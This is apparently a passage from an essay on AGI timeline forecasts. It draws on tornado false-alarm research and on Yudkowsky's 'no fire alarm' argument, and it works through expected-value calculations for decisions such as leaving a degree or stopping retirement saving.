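A larger study found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in their counties didn't predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who *thought* false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The paper concludes that worries about complacency "may be overblown". However, an effect may have been hard to detect because the ratio varied only to a limited extent. It averaged about 87%, and some 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect either.

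Missed storms do harm too. Black and Ashley counted 1,136 tornado deaths between 1986 and 2007, of which 23.7%, about 270, occurred where no warning was in force. Forecasters can miss fewer storms by warning on weaker evidence, but then they raise more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that giving people more notice and cutting false alarms affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more of one kind of error to reduce the other. Better information can reduce both kinds. When new radar arrived in the 1990s, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths per tornado fell by 45%.

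Forecasts about AI resemble storm warnings only loosely. One agency issues every tornado warning, by the same rules, and within about an hour everyone can know what happened. Claims about the last normal year come from unconnected writers who mean different things, and nobody announces when one has expired. Readers might still lump these writers together as "the AI people", and Kumari's claim about 2024 could then make them trust Little's claim about 2026 less. This is plausible, but the tornado studies don't measure it.

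Close calls may matter as well. *False alarms and close calls* (2007) proposes counting them separately from false alarms, because forecasting a storm that destroys the next town instead is a different kind of error from forecasting one that never comes. Amodei's forecast about code looks more like a close call, since it came roughly true at his own company eight months late. After a close call, it is sensible to keep listening to the forecaster but allow more time.

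### Waiting for an alarm that everyone accepts

Many people would rather wait for clear signs of AGI before preparing for it. Yudkowsky argues that no sign will be clear enough for everyone to accept, so people who wait for one will prepare too late.

He starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted 10% of the time. Each person was watching the others, who all looked calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

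Yudkowsky expects only ambiguous signs that AGI is near, because people can dismiss any impressive result by saying the task was easier than it looked, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Anyone outside the leading AI project knows less about it than Wright and Fermi knew about their own work, so a feeling that AGI is far away is poor evidence that it is.

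These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it was fifty years. A reader commented under the essay that a person rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 will always expect twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Being surprised at the end doesn't make that estimate wrong. So Wright may not have reasoned badly, but nobody could have relied on him for a warning.

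The essay's main prediction has held up well. People disagreed about whether o3 was AGI, and in October 2026 researchers were still divided over whether AGI already existed. Yudkowsky predicted people's behavior less well. He expected the heads of leading AI laboratories to keep dismissing the danger almost to the end, but several now warn about it in public, and many people have started to prepare without any agreed signal.

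Yudkowsky's argument removes one bad reason for waiting, which is that other people haven't agreed yet. It doesn't establish that the danger is real, or how much anyone should give up to prepare for it. The same reasoning could be used to justify acting on any alarm. People who fear an alien invasion can also say that by the time everybody agrees, it will be too late. Another reader made nearly this point, writing that the space industry has no alarm for aliens because nobody has seen a spaceship. Yudkowsky does borrow an example about aliens from Stuart Russell, but in that example astronomers have already seen the ship and know that it will land in thirty years.

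His practical advice is more modest than his argument might suggest. Anyone who says it is too early to act should be able to give a schedule of what to do and how long before the event to start. People who plan to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best current plan. That takes about four hours a year, which would be reasonable even for someone who thinks AGI is probably decades away.

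### Decisions that people tie to a date

Some people have already given up much more than that. Nate Soares, the president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, told *The Atlantic* in August 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. That month *Forbes* reported that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly because she feared AGI would kill her before she could graduate, and had gone to work for an AI safety organisation. In January 2026 Elon Musk said on a podcast that nobody needed to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years.

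Legislators also have to plan without a date. In 2025 the US Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI. Dario Amodei objected in *The New York Times* that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, though senators had other objections, including states' rights.

An invented example shows how such a choice depends on probability. A student has two years of an accounting degree left. She can leave now for a full-time job, which is the better plan if normal life ends in 2027, or finish the degree while working part-time. The table shows each plan's value to her over the next ten years, after costs.

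| | Normal life ends in 2027 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leave for a job now | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Finish the degree and work part-time | £25,000 | £110,000 |

If the year is right, leaving makes her £15,000 better off. If it is wrong, leaving costs her £50,000. The two plans are equally good when the chance that the year is right is

p = L/(L + G) = 50/(50 + 15) ≈ 77%

where L is what she loses by leaving if the year is wrong and G is what she gains if it is right. She should leave only if she is more than 77% sure. The calibrated forecaster described earlier gave 2027 a 12% chance. At 12%, finishing is worth about £99,800 on average and leaving about £57,600.

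A change in 2029 could also make the degree worthless, so suppose the first column applies to a change in any year up to the end of 2031, not only 2027. The forecaster's probability for that whole period is 51%, still well short of 77%. The student therefore needs only a rough idea of whether the change is almost certain to come before the degree has paid off, not whether it is more likely in 2028 or 2030.

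The answer depends on her circumstances. If leaving now would gain her £100,000, perhaps because she has a job offer that won't be repeated, the choice flips at 33%. People who leave university to work on AI safety may also count their work's possible benefit to everybody else, which makes G far larger than any salary. Blair's decision could be reasonable given her beliefs and still be a bad example for a student who would leave only to wait for the end.

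The formula also helps with the objection to Yudkowsky. A precaution that costs £100 if the alarm is false and leaves a person £5,000 better off if it is true is worth taking at any probability above about 2%, even without an agreed signal. But if G is the survival of humanity, the required probability falls almost to zero, and every prediction of doom seems worth acting on. Considering how likely the proposed action is to work avoids this problem. Leaving a degree does nothing to stop a catastrophe unless the student then does something useful, and money spent on one alarm isn't available for the next.

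Retirement saving depends even less on the year. Suppose a worker can spend £6,000 now or put it into a pension, where her employer adds £3,000, and suppose that investment growth just makes up for the wait. If she spends the money and normal life continues, she loses the employer's £3,000. If the pension turns out to be worthless, spending leaves her £6,000 better off. By the same formula, she should stop saving only if the chance of a worthless pension is above one in three. That chance covers the whole period until she retires, so it makes almost no difference whether the threshold date is 2027 or 2035. What AI does to the value of her savings matters much more. If AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich, the pension is useless to her, but if it takes her job and leaves prices where they are, she will need the money even more.

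A law can often work without a forecast of the year too. Amodei's objection required only that large changes might well come within ten years, and even many people with much later median dates would accept that. Legislators can also tie a duty to an event, such as one that begins six months after an independent tester finds that AI has passed a stated level. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay notes that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggests training people to respond to a signal chosen in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Writing the response into law beforehand would have some of the same effect, though legislators would have to trust the test.

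Running down savings is different because it requires a date. Someone with £60,000 who decides to spend it all before normal life ends, at £30,000 a year from January 2027, will run out of money at the end of 2028. By our forecaster's figures, there is a 74% chance that normal life will still be going on then.
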